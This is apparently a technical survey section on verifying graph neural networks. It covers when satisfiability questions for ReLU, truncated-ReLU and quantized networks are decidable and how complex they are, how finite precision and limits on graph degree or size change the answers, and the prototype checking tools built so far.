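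A local ReLU network can also check a product around a single node. Suppose v has three Y-neighbours, two Z-neighbours and six X-neighbours, and each Y-neighbour has two marked neighbours. Then v can add up the Y-neighbours' counts and compare the total with its number of X-neighbours. The total is guaranteed to be 3 × 2 only if each Y-neighbour has as many marked neighbours as v has Z-neighbours. To check this, the Y-neighbours need v's count of Z-neighbours, which they can receive along the edge from v in a bidirectional network. Benedikt and colleagues prove that satisfiability is undecidable for local bidirectional ReLU networks, again by a reduction from Hilbert's tenth problem.

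In a local, outgoing-only network, v's neighbours cannot receive v's count, so their total of 6 could just as well come from the counts 1, 2 and 3. Satisfiability is decidable for these networks, and Benedikt and colleagues show that it is NEXPTIME-complete.

ReLU allows infinitely many values, so an algorithm can't list them. In an outgoing-only network, it can instead describe them at every layer with formulas of Presburger arithmetic, because the neighbours' values do not depend on v or on each other, and every combination of neighbours is therefore possible. For example, if each neighbour of v can have the value 3 or 5, the possible sums are all numbers of the form 3m + 5n, where m and n are non-negative integers. In a bidirectional network, the neighbours' values can depend on v's own count, so the possible sums can involve products such as m × n, which Presburger arithmetic cannot express.

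### Accepting every node

Universal satisfiability, the question of whether a network accepts every node of some graph, has a similar boundary between decidable and undecidable cases. The table gives the results of Benedikt and colleagues for exact arithmetic, rational weights and 0/1 labels on directed graphs.

| Activation and aggregation | Edges | Satisfiability | Universal satisfiability |
|---|---|---|---|
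| Truncated ReLU, local | outgoing-only or bidirectional | PSPACE-complete | decidable |
| Truncated ReLU, readout | outgoing-only | open | open |
| Truncated ReLU, readout | bidirectional | undecidable | undecidable |
| ReLU, local | outgoing-only | NEXPTIME-complete | open |
| ReLU, local | bidirectional | undecidable | undecidable |
| ReLU, readout | outgoing-only or bidirectional | undecidable | undecidable |

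With a readout, satisfiability and universal satisfiability are equally hard. To reduce universal satisfiability to satisfiability, we can add layers that count the rejected nodes and accept if there are none. For the reverse reduction, the added layers count the accepted nodes and accept if there is at least one, so the network then accepts all nodes of a graph or none.

Local networks cannot count in this way. For local, outgoing-only ReLU networks, the difficulty may be that some networks, like the example network, accept every node only in graphs with cycles. The values around a cycle depend on each other, but the argument for satisfiability relies on neighbours being independent.

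### What changed in 2026

Chernobrovkin and colleagues have settled part of the second row. They prove that satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete for truncated-ReLU networks with a readout and integer weights, on directed graphs where the networks read only outgoing edges. Their hardness proofs use a tiling problem, which the next section describes.

We can see why the direction of the edges matters by counting the edges from Y-nodes to X-nodes at both ends. If all nodes of the same kind have the same numbers of edges, then

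$$N_Y \times (\text{edges to X-nodes per Y-node}) = N_X \times (\text{edges from Y-nodes per X-node})$$

where $N_Y$ and $N_X$ are the numbers of Y-nodes and X-nodes. In the multiplication example, this is 3 × 2 = 6 × 1. An outgoing-only network puts no condition on the last factor, so we only have to choose how many neighbours of each kind a node has, up to the number of such nodes in the graph. All the network's requirements are then linear in the unknown numbers, and an algorithm can solve them, although there may be exponentially many. A bidirectional network can put conditions on all four factors, so the equation multiplies unknowns. Local bidirectional networks with truncated ReLU avoid this problem because they put no conditions on the totals, and we can make as many copies of a node as we need.

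Chernobrovkin and colleagues state their result only for integer weights, but decidability also follows for rational weights. Translating a truncated-ReLU network with rational weights into MP² and back, as in the third section, gives an equivalent network with integer weights, which is outgoing-only if the original was. The new network can be exponentially larger, so this argument does not give the same complexity bound. Universal satisfiability is also decidable for these networks, because the readout makes it as hard as satisfiability.

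The literature describes the problem for networks with truncated ReLU and a readout both as undecidable, as in Schwarzentruber's lecture notes, and as NEXPTIME-complete. The two statements are compatible if the first refers to bidirectional networks or undirected graphs and the second to outgoing-only networks on directed graphs.

A second new result concerns undirected graphs. In *Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard*, Sälzer (2026) reports that Benedikt, Lu, Perry and Tan proved that satisfiability is decidable for truncated-ReLU networks that use local and global sums in separate layers, if the labels come from a finite set. The problem is undecidable if a single layer can combine the two sums.

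The multiplication example suggests why this matters. Each Y-node has to compare its number of X-neighbours with the number of Z-nodes in the whole graph. If the two sums are in different layers, truncated ReLU caps the first at 1 before the network can compare it with the second. Benedikt, Lu and Tan, in *Analysis of Logics with Arithmetic*, use a similar separation for C², the two-variable logic with counting. They compute a description of the set sizes possible when a formula is true, which one can then check against constraints on the whole graph.

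Many graph classifiers consist of local layers followed by one readout, so they already keep the sum over neighbours separate from the sum over all nodes. Their satisfiability is decidable with truncated ReLU and finitely many labels. Sälzer and Lange's network has the same structure, but its labels can be arbitrarily large. For networks with plain ReLU on undirected graphs, a common design, satisfiability is undecidable even without a readout.

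### What undecidability means for one trained network

Undecidability applies to a family of networks, not to a single network. For any particular network and claim, the answer is either yes or no, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct, though it may be hard to know which.

Many networks in an undecidable family are easy to check. For example, suppose we change the example network so that it uses plain ReLU and also subtracts the number of blue nodes that point to v:

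$$y(v) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{blue nodes that } v \text{ points to} \;-\; \text{blue nodes that point to } v \;-\; 2\cdot\text{red}(v)\big)$$

This network is local and bidirectional, so it belongs to a family for which no algorithm can decide the question. Even so, one line is enough to prove that every node it accepts points to at least one blue node. The subtracted terms are never negative, so y(v) ≥ 1 requires the first term to be at least 1.

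If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they cannot settle the question for some other networks in the family. By Matiyasevich's theorem, one can write down a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly if these axioms contradict each other. The reduction turns this equation into a specific ReLU network. If the axioms are consistent, the network accepts no node of any graph, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that the axioms cannot prove this.

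A trained network probably doesn't contain such an encoding. The reductions depend on exact comparisons between counts of any size, and a weight of 1.0001 instead of 1 would make a comparison wrong once the counts were large enough. This suggests that many trained networks can be checked, but it doesn't prove that a given one can.

A verifier can still prove claims about these networks if it is allowed to answer "unknown". One method is to ignore some of the relationships between values. In the proof above, we let the number of blue nodes that point to v be any nonnegative number, even if no real graph could produce it. If no violation exists among these looser possibilities, the claim is true on every graph. If the method finds a violation, it may be one that no graph can produce, so the verifier has to look for a real graph or answer "unknown".

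Developers can also avoid the problem when they design the network, by using truncated ReLU instead of ReLU and either leaving out the readout or putting it in a separate layer. Or they can use a monotonic network, as in the previous section.

All the undecidability proofs in this section also assume exact arithmetic and graphs of unlimited size. The sums must stay correct however large they become, but a computer that stores each sum in a fixed number of bits must eventually round it or cut it off.

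## What changes when the network computes with finite-precision numbers?

Researchers call a network quantized if it stores each number in a fixed number of bits, often 32. The definition also includes 64-bit numbers, although in everyday use the word usually refers to small formats such as 8 bits.

A proof about a network with exact arithmetic may not hold for the finite-precision network that runs. But finite precision also limits each node to finitely many possible values, so some verification problems that are undecidable in exact arithmetic become decidable.

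### When a proof no longer holds

An 8-bit signed integer can be any whole number from −128 to 127. A fixed-point format keeps the same number of digits after the point for every number. A floating-point format keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, so the gaps between consecutive numbers grow with the numbers' magnitude. If a result is too large for an integer format, some systems saturate, keeping the largest possible number. Others wrap around, so 127 + 1 gives −128.

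In each row of the table, the network accepts v if the value is at least 1.

| Cause of error | Format | Value at v | Neighbours of v | Exact result | Computed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | fixed-point, four decimals | ⅓ × #blue | 3 blue | 1, accept | 3 × 0.3333 = 0.9999, reject |
| Saturation | 8-bit integers | #red − #blue | 130 red, 128 blue | 2, accept | 127 − 127 = 0, reject |
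| Wraparound | 8-bit integers | #blue − 2 × red, with v not red | 128 blue | 128, accept | −128, reject |
| Order of summation | 64-bit floating-point | sum of neighbours' values | 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 | 1, accept | 0.9999999999999999, reject |

The wraparound row uses the example network. In exact arithmetic, the network accepts every node with at least three blue neighbours, in any graph. With wraparound, a node with 128 blue neighbours is a counterexample. With saturation, the claim still holds because the count stops at 127.

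In the last row, adding the same three numbers in the opposite order gives exactly 1. So with floating-point numbers, the answer depends on the order in which the software goes through the neighbours, and the same graph can get two different answers if we number its nodes differently. GNNs don't have this problem in exact arithmetic.

Rounded weights are the easiest of these errors to handle, since we can build the formula from the stored weight 0.3333 instead of ⅓. Errors that arise while the network adds up the values of a node's neighbours are harder to handle, because a formula about exact sums does not represent them.

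Finite precision can also make a false claim true. The first section's modified network rejects every node with more than 1,000 blue neighbours, so in exact arithmetic it is false that every node with at least three blue neighbours is accepted. In saturating 8-bit arithmetic, the count never exceeds 127 and the constant −1,000 becomes −128. The claim then holds because the count is always too low to trigger this rejection.

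### The linear-constrained validity problem

Sälzer and colleagues make the arithmetic part of the problem. Their linear-constrained validity problem is the one from the second section, with one list of linear inequalities for the chosen node's labels and another for the outputs. The network is local and outgoing-only, and all labels, weights and intermediate results belong to the same finite set of numbers, 𝕂.

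The bot detector from the second section has two outputs. If x is the number of messages an account sends per minute, then y₁ = ReLU(x/125), and y₂ is the sum of the neighbours' x values divided by 1,000. A high y₁ marks the account as a bot, and a high y₂ marks it as part of a network of bots. Sälzer and colleagues use 32-bit fixed-point numbers with four decimals, which can represent the weights 1/125 (0.008) and 1/1,000 (0.001) exactly. With two decimals, the weights would round to 0.01 and 0, and two of the following three verdicts would change.

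| Claim | Four decimals | Two decimals |
|---|---|---|
| If x ≥ 100, then y₁ ≥ 0.6 | valid | valid |
| If x ≥ 100, then y₁ ≥ 0.9 | fails, since x = 100 gives 0.8 | valid, since x = 100 gives 1 |
| If the neighbours' total is at least 1,000, then y₂ ≥ 1 | valid | fails, since y₂ is always 0 |

To check a claim, Sälzer and colleagues use a tableau system, a set of rules that tries to build a counterexample one choice at a time. For the second claim with four decimals, it can proceed as follows:

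1. Require x ≥ 100 and y₁ < 0.9 at the chosen node, together with the equations that define y₁ and y₂.
2. Choose y₁ = 0.8. Then ReLU(x/125) must be 0.8, so x must be 100.
3. Choose y₂ = 1. Then the neighbours' x values must add up to 1,000. Choose four neighbours with 250 each.
4. No label has two different values, so these choices describe a counterexample.

The neighbours don't affect this violation, but the rules must still give every expression a value. A claim is valid if every series of choices fails. Each step has finitely many options because 𝕂 is finite, but there can be very many. In this format, more than two billion values of x satisfy x ≥ 100, so the proof of the first claim is too long to write out by hand. Sälzer and colleagues have a Python prototype.

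The procedure needs only polynomial memory. It processes one neighbour at a time and keeps a running total for each sum instead of a list of neighbours. With m sums and b-bit numbers, the running totals have at most 2^(mb) combinations of values. If a combination occurs twice, the neighbours processed in between have no net effect on the totals, so we can leave them out. A counter with mb bits is therefore enough to count the neighbours, even if nodes may have any number of them.

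### Almost any activation function

This argument works for any activation function whose values can be checked with memory polynomial in the number of bits, provided the results of additions and multiplications can be checked within the same bound. Sälzer and colleagues prove that the linear-constrained validity problem is PSPACE-complete for local, outgoing-only networks on directed graphs with labels in 𝕂. The number of bits is part of the input and is written in unary.

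The problem is PSPACE-hard even with three-bit numbers, because the hardness proof only requires counting to 3. Finite precision does reduce the complexity for plain ReLU, however. In exact arithmetic with rational weights and 0/1 labels, satisfiability for local, outgoing-only ReLU networks is NEXPTIME-complete.

The difference is greater for smooth functions such as the sigmoid. In an 8-bit format, the sigmoid is a table with 256 entries. In exact arithmetic it has infinitely many values and never becomes constant, so the earlier methods for truncated ReLU and ReLU do not apply. Even running the network on one graph can be a problem, because the algorithm may have to decide whether an expression with nested exponentials exactly equals the threshold. Computing more digits settles this only if the two numbers differ. Alfred Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide every first-order statement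 about the real numbers with exponentiation. In 1996 Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie gave an algorithm that is guaranteed to work if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory, is true.

Sälzer and colleagues also adapt their rules to weighted sums, maxima and means. The rules for means compute the rounded mean, so they don't require an answer to the open question of which logic matches the exact networks.

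### A logic with global readout

Chernobrovkin and colleagues extend the method to networks with a global readout. Their logic, qL, builds expressions from constants and labels in five ways:

$$\alpha(\vartheta), \qquad agg(\vartheta), \qquad agg_\forall(\vartheta), \qquad \vartheta + \vartheta', \qquad c \times \vartheta$$

Here α is the activation function, agg(ϑ) is the sum of ϑ over the node's neighbours, and agg_∀(ϑ) is the sum of ϑ over all nodes. A formula has the form ϑ ≥ k. The example network becomes α(agg(blue) + (−2) × red) ≥ 1.

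The logic has no symbols for "not" and "or", but ReLU can replace them when the expressions have integer values. The negation of ϑ ≥ 0 is −ϑ − 1 ≥ 0. To express that ϑ₁ ≥ 0 or ϑ₂ ≥ 0, we can write

$$\vartheta_1 + \text{ReLU}(\vartheta_2 - \vartheta_1) \geq 0$$

because the left side equals the larger of the two values. Specifications and networks can therefore use the same language.

A drawback is that the specification then uses the same limited arithmetic as the network. For example, the specification "v has more red neighbours than blue ones" can be written as agg(red) − agg(blue) ≥ 1. At a node with 130 red and 128 blue neighbours, the 8-bit network in the saturation row of the first table wrongly rejects, but the 8-bit specification is also false there, so an equivalence check would find no difference between them. Catching the error would require a specification with a wider number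 format than the network's.

### Sorting every node into kinds

If the network has no readout, an algorithm can check one branch of a tree and then erase it. A readout makes this harder, because every node contributes to totals that affect all the others. Chernobrovkin and colleagues therefore sort all the graph's nodes into kinds at once.

A kind gives a value in 𝕂 to every expression in the formula. The values must be consistent at the node itself, and logicians call such an assignment a Hintikka set. One Hintikka set for the example network is

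$$\text{red}=1, \quad \text{blue}=0, \quad agg(\text{blue})=3, \quad (-2)\times\text{red}=-2, \quad agg(\text{blue})+(-2)\times\text{red}=1, \quad \alpha(\ldots)=1$$

Changing the sum from 1 to 2 would make the set inconsistent, because 3 − 2 is 1. The value of agg(blue) can be anything at this stage, since checking it requires information about other nodes. With 8-bit numbers, the values of red, blue and agg(blue) are free and determine the rest, so even this small network has 256³ Hintikka sets, or about 17 million. In general, a formula of size s can have up to 2^(bs) Hintikka sets with b-bit numbers.

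For each Hintikka set H, let X_H be the set of nodes of that kind and S_H the set of nodes they point to. Let X_{ϑ=k} be the set of nodes where ϑ has the value k. Chernobrovkin and colleagues write one long formula about the sizes of these sets, with the following conditions:

- Every node belongs to exactly one X_H.
- If X_H is not empty and H gives agg(ϑ) the value k, then the neighbours' values add up to k:

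$$\sum_{k'} |S_H \cap X_{\vartheta=k'}| \times k' = k$$

- If some node gives agg_∀(ϑ) the value k, then the same kind of sum over the whole graph equals k:

$$\sum_{k'} |X_{\vartheta=k'}| \times k' = k$$

- At least one node makes the original formula true.

If sets with these properties exist, we can turn them into a graph by giving each node of kind H an edge to every node in S_H. All nodes of the same kind then have the same neighbours, which is harmless because an outgoing-only network ignores how many edges arrive at a node. Conversely, given a graph that satisfies the original formula, we can pick one node of each kind H and let S_H be the set of its neighbours. Picking one node corrects an error in the printed proof, which puts the neighbours of all nodes of that kind into S_H and can therefore make the sum too large.

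The long formula is in QFBAPA, the language for set sizes from the fourth section, except that it uses the arithmetic of 𝕂. To solve it, an algorithm guesses the value in 𝕂 of each set size and checks the arithmetic. It then uses an ordinary QFBAPA procedure to check whether sets of those sizes exist. If a size has saturated, the set can have any number of elements at or above the limit. This takes non-deterministic polynomial time in the length of the long formula. Since that length is exponential in the size of the original formula, satisfiability for qL is in NEXPTIME.

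This method depends on the network being outgoing-only. The undecidability proofs of the previous section do not apply to bidirectional quantized networks, because they rely on comparing counts of any size. With saturating integers and a fixed order of summation, counts matter only up to some limit. Such a network should therefore be equivalent to a formula in C², the two-variable logic with counting, for which satisfiability on finite graphs is decidable.

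### Tiling an exponentially large grid

Chernobrovkin and colleagues use a tiling puzzle to show that the problem is as hard as any in NEXPTIME. A Wang tile is a square with a colour on each side. Given a list of tile types and the first n tiles of the bottom row, the question is whether copies of the tiles can fill a 2^n by 2^n grid so that touching sides have the same colour. The grid is a torus, so its top row also touches its bottom row and its right column touches its left column. Such puzzles can be very hard because the rows can represent the successive steps of a computation that runs for exponential time.

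The reduction represents each square by a node whose labels give its tile and its two coordinates in binary. The coordinates need only 2n labels, even though the grid has more than a trillion squares when n = 20. The graph has only one type of edge, so each square points to two intermediate nodes, labelled "north" and "east", and each of these points to the next square in that direction. The formula requires each step to increase the corresponding coordinate by one and the colours of adjacent tiles to match.

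A tree can satisfy all these conditions up to any depth, even if the puzzle has no solution. In a tree, going north and then east leads to a different node from going east and then north. The two nodes have the same coordinates but could have different tiles. The readout prevents this by allowing at most 4^n nodes that represent squares. All 4^n pairs of coordinates must occur, so each occurs exactly once, and both routes lead to the same node.

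For quantized ReLU networks with a global readout, on directed graphs with labels in 𝕂, consistency is therefore NEXPTIME-complete, and sufficiency and necessity are coNEXPTIME-complete. The upper bounds hold for any activation function computable in time exponential in the number of bits.

In the hardness proof, the network must count up to 4^n, so the number of bits has to grow with the size of the puzzle. A signed 8-bit integer is large enough for a grid of at most 8 by 8, so the theorem does not apply when all networks have 8 bits. The problem is still PSPACE-hard in that case, by the three-bit result for networks without a readout.

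### Cheap to run, expensive to verify

On a given graph, a readout adds one sum per layer, which the network can compute once and use at every node. The protein graphs that Chernobrovkin and colleagues use for training average 2,245 nodes and 61,318 edges. A local layer needs at least one addition per edge, so the readout increases the number of additions by less than 4%.

In verification the graph is unknown, so the algorithm has to find node counts that agree with all the totals. The totals affect which kinds of node are possible, and the nodes determine the totals. The method above therefore handles exponentially many set sizes together.

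### How much accuracy quantization costs

Chernobrovkin and colleagues also tested whether quantized networks with readout are accurate enough to be useful. They trained 9,000 models on random graphs with 40 to 50 nodes, covering ten activation functions, three target properties, ten vector sizes, three learning rates and depths of one to ten layers. The simplest target property was that between 8 and 10 blue nodes are not neighbours of v. Converting the trained weights to 8-bit integers in PyTorch, without retraining, generally changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. For two-layer networks, the largest changes were about 2.5 points, with truncated ReLU on slightly larger graphs.

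Another 80 models, covering eight activation functions and one to ten layers, predicted the functions of proteins from a network of their interactions. Using 8-bit weights changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points and made the model files 74% smaller, but the models ran at about the same speed.

For protein models with one to three layers, Chernobrovkin and colleagues also simulated widths of 32, 16, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 2 bits. They report that accuracy losses stayed below 3% down to 6 bits, but that accuracy fell markedly at 5 bits and below. Accuracy collapsed at 2 bits. Above that width, the largest loss was about 7%, between 5 and 4 bits with the smooth activation function GELU. Some models lost up to 2.6% between 32 and 16 bits, where rounding errors should be tiny. The test set contained only two graphs, so part of the smaller losses may be noise.

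In some cases, graph size affected accuracy much more than precision did. For one target property, one-layer ReLU networks with full precision were 22.5 percentage points less accurate on graphs with 51 to 60 nodes than on their training graphs. Two networks with similar average accuracy can also give different answers, so a property proved for the original model can fail for its 8-bit version.

### The gap for floating-point networks

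One step in the upper-bound proof for networks with readout does not work for every number format. The set-size formula multiplies a value k′ by the number of neighbours that have it, while the network adds k′ once for each of them. The proof needs both to give the same result:

$$(1 + 1 + \ldots + 1) \times k' = k' + k' + \ldots + k'$$

Chernobrovkin and colleagues state in a footnote that this is true for some fixed-point arithmetics but not for floating-point arithmetic. Their appendix includes a program to test this but doesn't list the formats that pass. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, 10 × 0.1 is 1, but adding 0.1 ten times gives 0.9999999999999999. If the threshold is 1, the network rejects a node where the formula is true.

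In fixed-point formats too, multiplying a value by the number of neighbours can give a different result from adding it once per neighbour. Sälzer and colleagues describe a 16-bit format with four decimals, whose largest number is 3.2767. Adding 0.1 ten times gives exactly 1 in this format. But the number of neighbours, 10, is too large to represent, so if the format saturates at 3.2767, multiplying gives only about 0.33.

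Chernobrovkin and colleagues acknowledge a separate limitation, the order of summation. Their formula groups the neighbours by value, adds up each group and then adds the results. Suppose a node has 200 neighbours with the value 1 and 200 with the value −1, and integers saturate at 127 and −127. The formula gives 127 − 127 = 0. A program that adds the neighbours one by one, positive ones first, reaches 127 and then goes down to −73.

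The consequences for a deployed model depend on its architecture. PyTorch Geometric, a standard library for GNNs, uses 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point numbers. For local networks, the PSPACE result still seems to apply, because the tableau procedure adds neighbours one at a time with the format's own addition and never replaces a sum by a product. It also tries the neighbours in every order, so a claim it proves holds for every order of one-by-one addition. The procedure does not cover adding numbers in blocks and then combining the results, as parallel hardware may do.

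The published proof does not establish the NEXPTIME upper bound for floating-point networks with a readout. These networks include the models in the experiments above, which have 8-bit weights but keep the node vectors in floating point between operations. The hardness proof still holds, provided the format can represent counts up to 4^n exactly.

The proof looks repairable, and the gap does not suggest that the problem is undecidable. Instead of multiplying, an algorithm could simulate adding k′ repeatedly. The total can only move in one direction, so it stops changing after at most 2^b additions, where b is the number of bits. This would still take only exponential time if the network adds the neighbours' values in sorted order.

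A proof about exact arithmetic can also carry over to a floating-point network if it leaves enough margin for rounding error. Adding 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1 in any order in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic causes an error of at most about 0.06. If the exact sum always differs from the threshold by more than that, rounding in this sum cannot change the answer. The possible error grows with the number of neighbours, so a fixed margin is enough only if the number of neighbours per node is limited.

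## Does limiting the size or degree of the graphs make checking easier?

Limiting the degree of a graph, which is the largest number of neighbours any of its nodes has, also helps when the arithmetic is exact. Some undecidable problems become decidable if we admit only graphs whose degree, or number of nodes, is at most a fixed bound. A proof then covers only the graphs within that bound.

### Listing the tree shapes

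Sälzer and Lange give an algorithm that decides whether some admissible pointed graph makes a local node classifier produce an output of a given kind. The classifier uses ReLU and exact arithmetic, and the graphs are undirected, with real-valued labels and degree at most d.

A network with L layers gives the same answer at v as at the root of the unfolding from the fourth section. If no node of the graph has more than d neighbours, the same is true of the tree, so there are only finitely many tree shapes when we ignore the labels. (If the specification restricts labels more than L edges away, the trees have to be deeper.) For each shape, the algorithm does the following:

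1. It builds an ordinary feedforward network whose inputs are the labels of all the tree's nodes. The shape determines each node's neighbours, so every sum over neighbours becomes a fixed sum of particular values.
2. It decides whether some labels meet the input conditions and make the output meet the output condition.

Take the example network and the shape in which v has two neighbours. If r is the red label of v, and b₁ and b₂ are the blue labels of its neighbours, the feedforward network is

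$$y = \text{truncated ReLU}(b_1 + b_2 - 2r)$$

To test the claim that two blue neighbours suffice, we set b₁ = b₂ = 1 and check whether y can be less than 1. It can whenever r is more than ½.

The second step is the reachability problem for feedforward networks, which is NP-complete. Each ReLU outputs either 0 or its input. Once we choose one of these for every ReLU, the network is linear, and linear programming can decide whether suitable labels exist. With n ReLUs there are at most 2^n choices. If no shape gives a violation, no graph of degree at most d contains one, however large.

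The number of shapes grows very quickly. Each node below the root has at most d − 1 children, because one of its neighbours is its parent.

| Layers | Shapes with degree at most 3 | Shapes with degree at most 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 70 |
| 3 | 286 | 82,251 |
| 4 | 52,394 | about 2 × 10^14 |
| 5 | about 2 billion | about 4 × 10^42 |

With degree 3 and five layers, even the largest tree has only 94 nodes. A non-deterministic algorithm can guess one tree shape and solve one feedforward problem for it. The tree's size is exponential in the number of layers, so this puts the problem in NEXPTIME. If the number of layers is fixed and the degree bound d is written in unary, the tree has polynomial size and the problem is in NP.

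A degree limit does not help with graph classifiers in general, since Sälzer and Lange's impossibility proof uses only graphs of degree four.

### Why degree three is already hard

With a degree limit of two, the tree is a path of at most 2L + 1 nodes, so the problem is in NP for any number of layers. In November 2026, Sälzer proved that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard with a degree limit of three, for local networks with truncated ReLU and exact arithmetic, on undirected graphs with rational labels. The proof also works for plain ReLU. Previously, the problem was known to be in NEXPTIME but only PSPACE-hard, so the new result makes it NEXPTIME-complete when the degree limit is written in unary.

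The proof uses Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, each with one symbol, and a head at one of the squares. The machine's state and the symbol at the head determine which steps it can take next. In each step, it writes a symbol, may change its state, and moves the head one square left or right. Any problem in NEXPTIME can be solved by a non-deterministic machine in at most 2^h steps, where h is polynomial in the length of the input. For each input, Sälzer constructs a network that accepts some graph of degree at most three exactly when the machine can reach an accepting state.

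A configuration consists of the machine's state, the symbol at the head, and the contents of the tape on both sides of the head. One node's label can store these in three numbers. Suppose the symbols are numbered 1 to 8, with 8 standing for a blank square. If the squares to the right of the head contain 3, 1 and 4, followed only by blanks, the number for that side is 0.314888..., which is rational. A second number stores the left side in the same way, reading away from the head. The third identifies the state and the symbol at the head.

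Each step of the machine is then simple arithmetic. Suppose the head writes a 5 and moves right. The number x for the left side becomes (x + 5)/10, which puts a 5 in front of its digits. The 3 is now at the head, so the number for the right side becomes 10 × 0.314888... − 3 = 0.14888.... The network can check that 3 is the right number to subtract. The digits 0 and 9 never occur, so every valid number lies between 0.111... and 0.888.... Subtracting 2 or 4 would give 1.14888... or −0.85111..., both outside this range.

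Each possible kind of step therefore corresponds to a list of linear equations and inequalities. The network computes an error between 0 and 1 for each list and takes the smallest, using

$$\min(x, y) = \text{truncated ReLU}\big(x - \text{truncated ReLU}(x - y)\big)$$

The result is 0 exactly when one of the lists holds. This way of expressing "or" also works for fractional errors, unlike the formula in Sälzer and Lange's reduction.

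The obvious way to check a run of 2^h steps would be a chain of 2^h nodes, one for each step. But a local network would need about 2^h layers to carry an error from one end of the chain to the other. Sälzer uses a binary tree of height h instead. Each node stores two configurations, the first and last of some stretch of the run, and the network checks these conditions:

- The root stores the machine's initial configuration and an accepting one.
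- The left child of a node covers the first half of its stretch and the right child the second half. The left child must start where the parent starts, the right child must end where the parent ends, and the left child must end where the right child starts.
- At a leaf, the second configuration must follow from the first in one step. A leaf may also repeat an accepting configuration, so that shorter runs fit the tree.

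A tree of height 20 is enough to check a run of more than a million steps. Each node has at most three neighbours: its parent and two children. The network's first layer checks the conditions at every node. In each of the next h layers, where h is the tree's height, every node adds its neighbours' errors to its own, so any error in the tree reaches the root.

The network receives only the sum of the neighbours' labels, so it needs a way to separate them. Each label has two blocks of seven entries for every level of the tree, one for the left side and one for the right. A node puts a 1 and its two configurations in its own block and 0 everywhere else. If the 1s in a block add up to 1, exactly one neighbour uses that block, and the sum contains that neighbour's configurations unchanged. For a tree of height 20, a label has 294 entries.

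The problem is this hard because labels can be very long. A machine can fill 2^h tape squares in 2^h steps, so a label that stores the tape may need a million digits even when h = 20. If the labels come from {0, 1} or another fixed finite set, the same problem is in PSPACE, because a branch-by-branch search like the one in the fourth section stores only numbers with polynomially many digits. The 32-bit or 64-bit labels of a deployed network cannot store long tapes either, so the result mainly concerns exact arithmetic.

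Sälzer says that the AI model GPT-6 Astra proposed the idea for this proof. The model also helped check and refine the arguments, and Sälzer wrote the paper.

### Limiting the number of nodes

A size limit also works for networks with a readout, because fixing the set of nodes fixes which terms the readout adds up. Chernobrovkin and colleagues study quantized ReLU networks with a readout on directed graphs with at most N nodes, where N is written in unary. Deciding whether a violation exists is then NP-complete, and deciding whether there is none is coNP-complete.

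Deciding whether a violation exists is in NP because a graph with N nodes has a short description. For example, a graph with 100 nodes and ten 8-bit labels per node takes 10,000 bits for the edges and 8,000 for the labels. An algorithm can guess these bits, run the network and evaluate the specification in polynomial time. The problem is NP-hard even for N = 1, because a single node's labels can serve as the variables of a propositional formula, as in the fourth section.

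If N is written in decimal instead, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete again, because a few digits allow an enormous graph. The grids in the tiling proof of the previous section have 3 × 4^n nodes, counting the intermediate ones, and that number has only about 0.6n digits.

The next table compares the complexity of finding a violation under each limit, with d and N in unary. Some entries follow from the arguments above rather than from a published theorem. For example, the PSPACE entry for ReLU relies on the values still having polynomially many digits after L layers when each node has at most d neighbours.

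| Network and graphs | Labels | No limit | Degree at most d | At most N nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, truncated ReLU, exact, undirected | 0/1 | PSPACE-complete | in PSPACE | NP-complete |
| Local, ReLU, exact, undirected | 0/1 | undecidable | in PSPACE | NP-complete |
| Local, ReLU, exact, undirected | rational | undecidable | NEXPTIME-complete | NP-complete |
| Readout, ReLU, quantized, directed | quantized | NEXPTIME-complete | NEXPTIME-complete | NP-complete |

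In the last row, the degree limit d applies to outgoing edges. A limit of 2 or more does not change the complexity, because no node in the grids has more than two outgoing edges.

### A prototype with one and two nodes

Chernobrovkin and colleagues also built a prototype for size-limited checking. It translates a trained PyTorch model into a C program that includes conditions on the input graph and the output. ESBMC, a verification tool for C programs, turns the program into one large formula in which the edges and labels are unknowns. A solver then searches for values that violate the output condition.

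The solver can represent ReLU and truncated ReLU exactly, because they consist of straight pieces. Functions that use exponentials, such as the sigmoid, are unsuitable unless one approximates them. Trained networks also often contain batch normalization, which rescales each value p to

$$\frac{\gamma\,(p - \mu)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta$$

After training, everything here except p is constant, so the prototype computes a and c in advance and gives the solver the linear expression ap + c, which has no square root.

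An appendix to the paper's extended version gives run times for two networks, both with a readout. One is a tiny test network with three layers and three entries per layer. The other is a trained ReLU network with one layer and two entries. A dash means the appendix lists no run.

| Nodes | Possible sets of edges | Test network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.09 s | 16.8 s |
| 2 | 16 | 0.10 s | 5,421 s |
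| 3 | 512 | 0.85 s | – |
| 4 | 65,536 | 2.6 s | – |
| 5 | 33.6 million | 10.4 s | – |
| 6 | 68.7 billion | 32.7 s | – |

For the trained network, going from one node to two increased the solving time from 17 seconds to an hour and a half. Chernobrovkin and colleagues explain that each node adds unknowns for its labels, sums and activations, and that each ReLU adds a case distinction. The solver does not test graphs one at a time. From five to six nodes, the number of possible edge sets grows 2,048-fold, while the time for the test network triples. If the time kept tripling with each added node, 20 nodes, one fewer than the number of atoms in an aspirin molecule, would take about five years.

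They present the tool as a proof of concept and a baseline for later work, and suggest comparing it with integer linear programming. The running times therefore show the limits of one direct translation, and a better one could be much faster.

### What a bounded verdict certifies

A counterexample within the size or degree limit also refutes the claim about all graphs. Counterexamples from a tool like the prototype are worth rerunning on the original model, because the solver analyses a translation of it. For example, PyTorch stores quantized weight matrices with rows and columns in the opposite order from the C program, so if the translation doesn't swap them, the solver checks a different network.

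If the search finds no violation in graphs with up to N nodes, a larger graph could still violate the specification. For example, checking only graphs with up to 1,000 nodes, or only graphs of degree up to 1,000, cannot distinguish the first section's modified network from the original.

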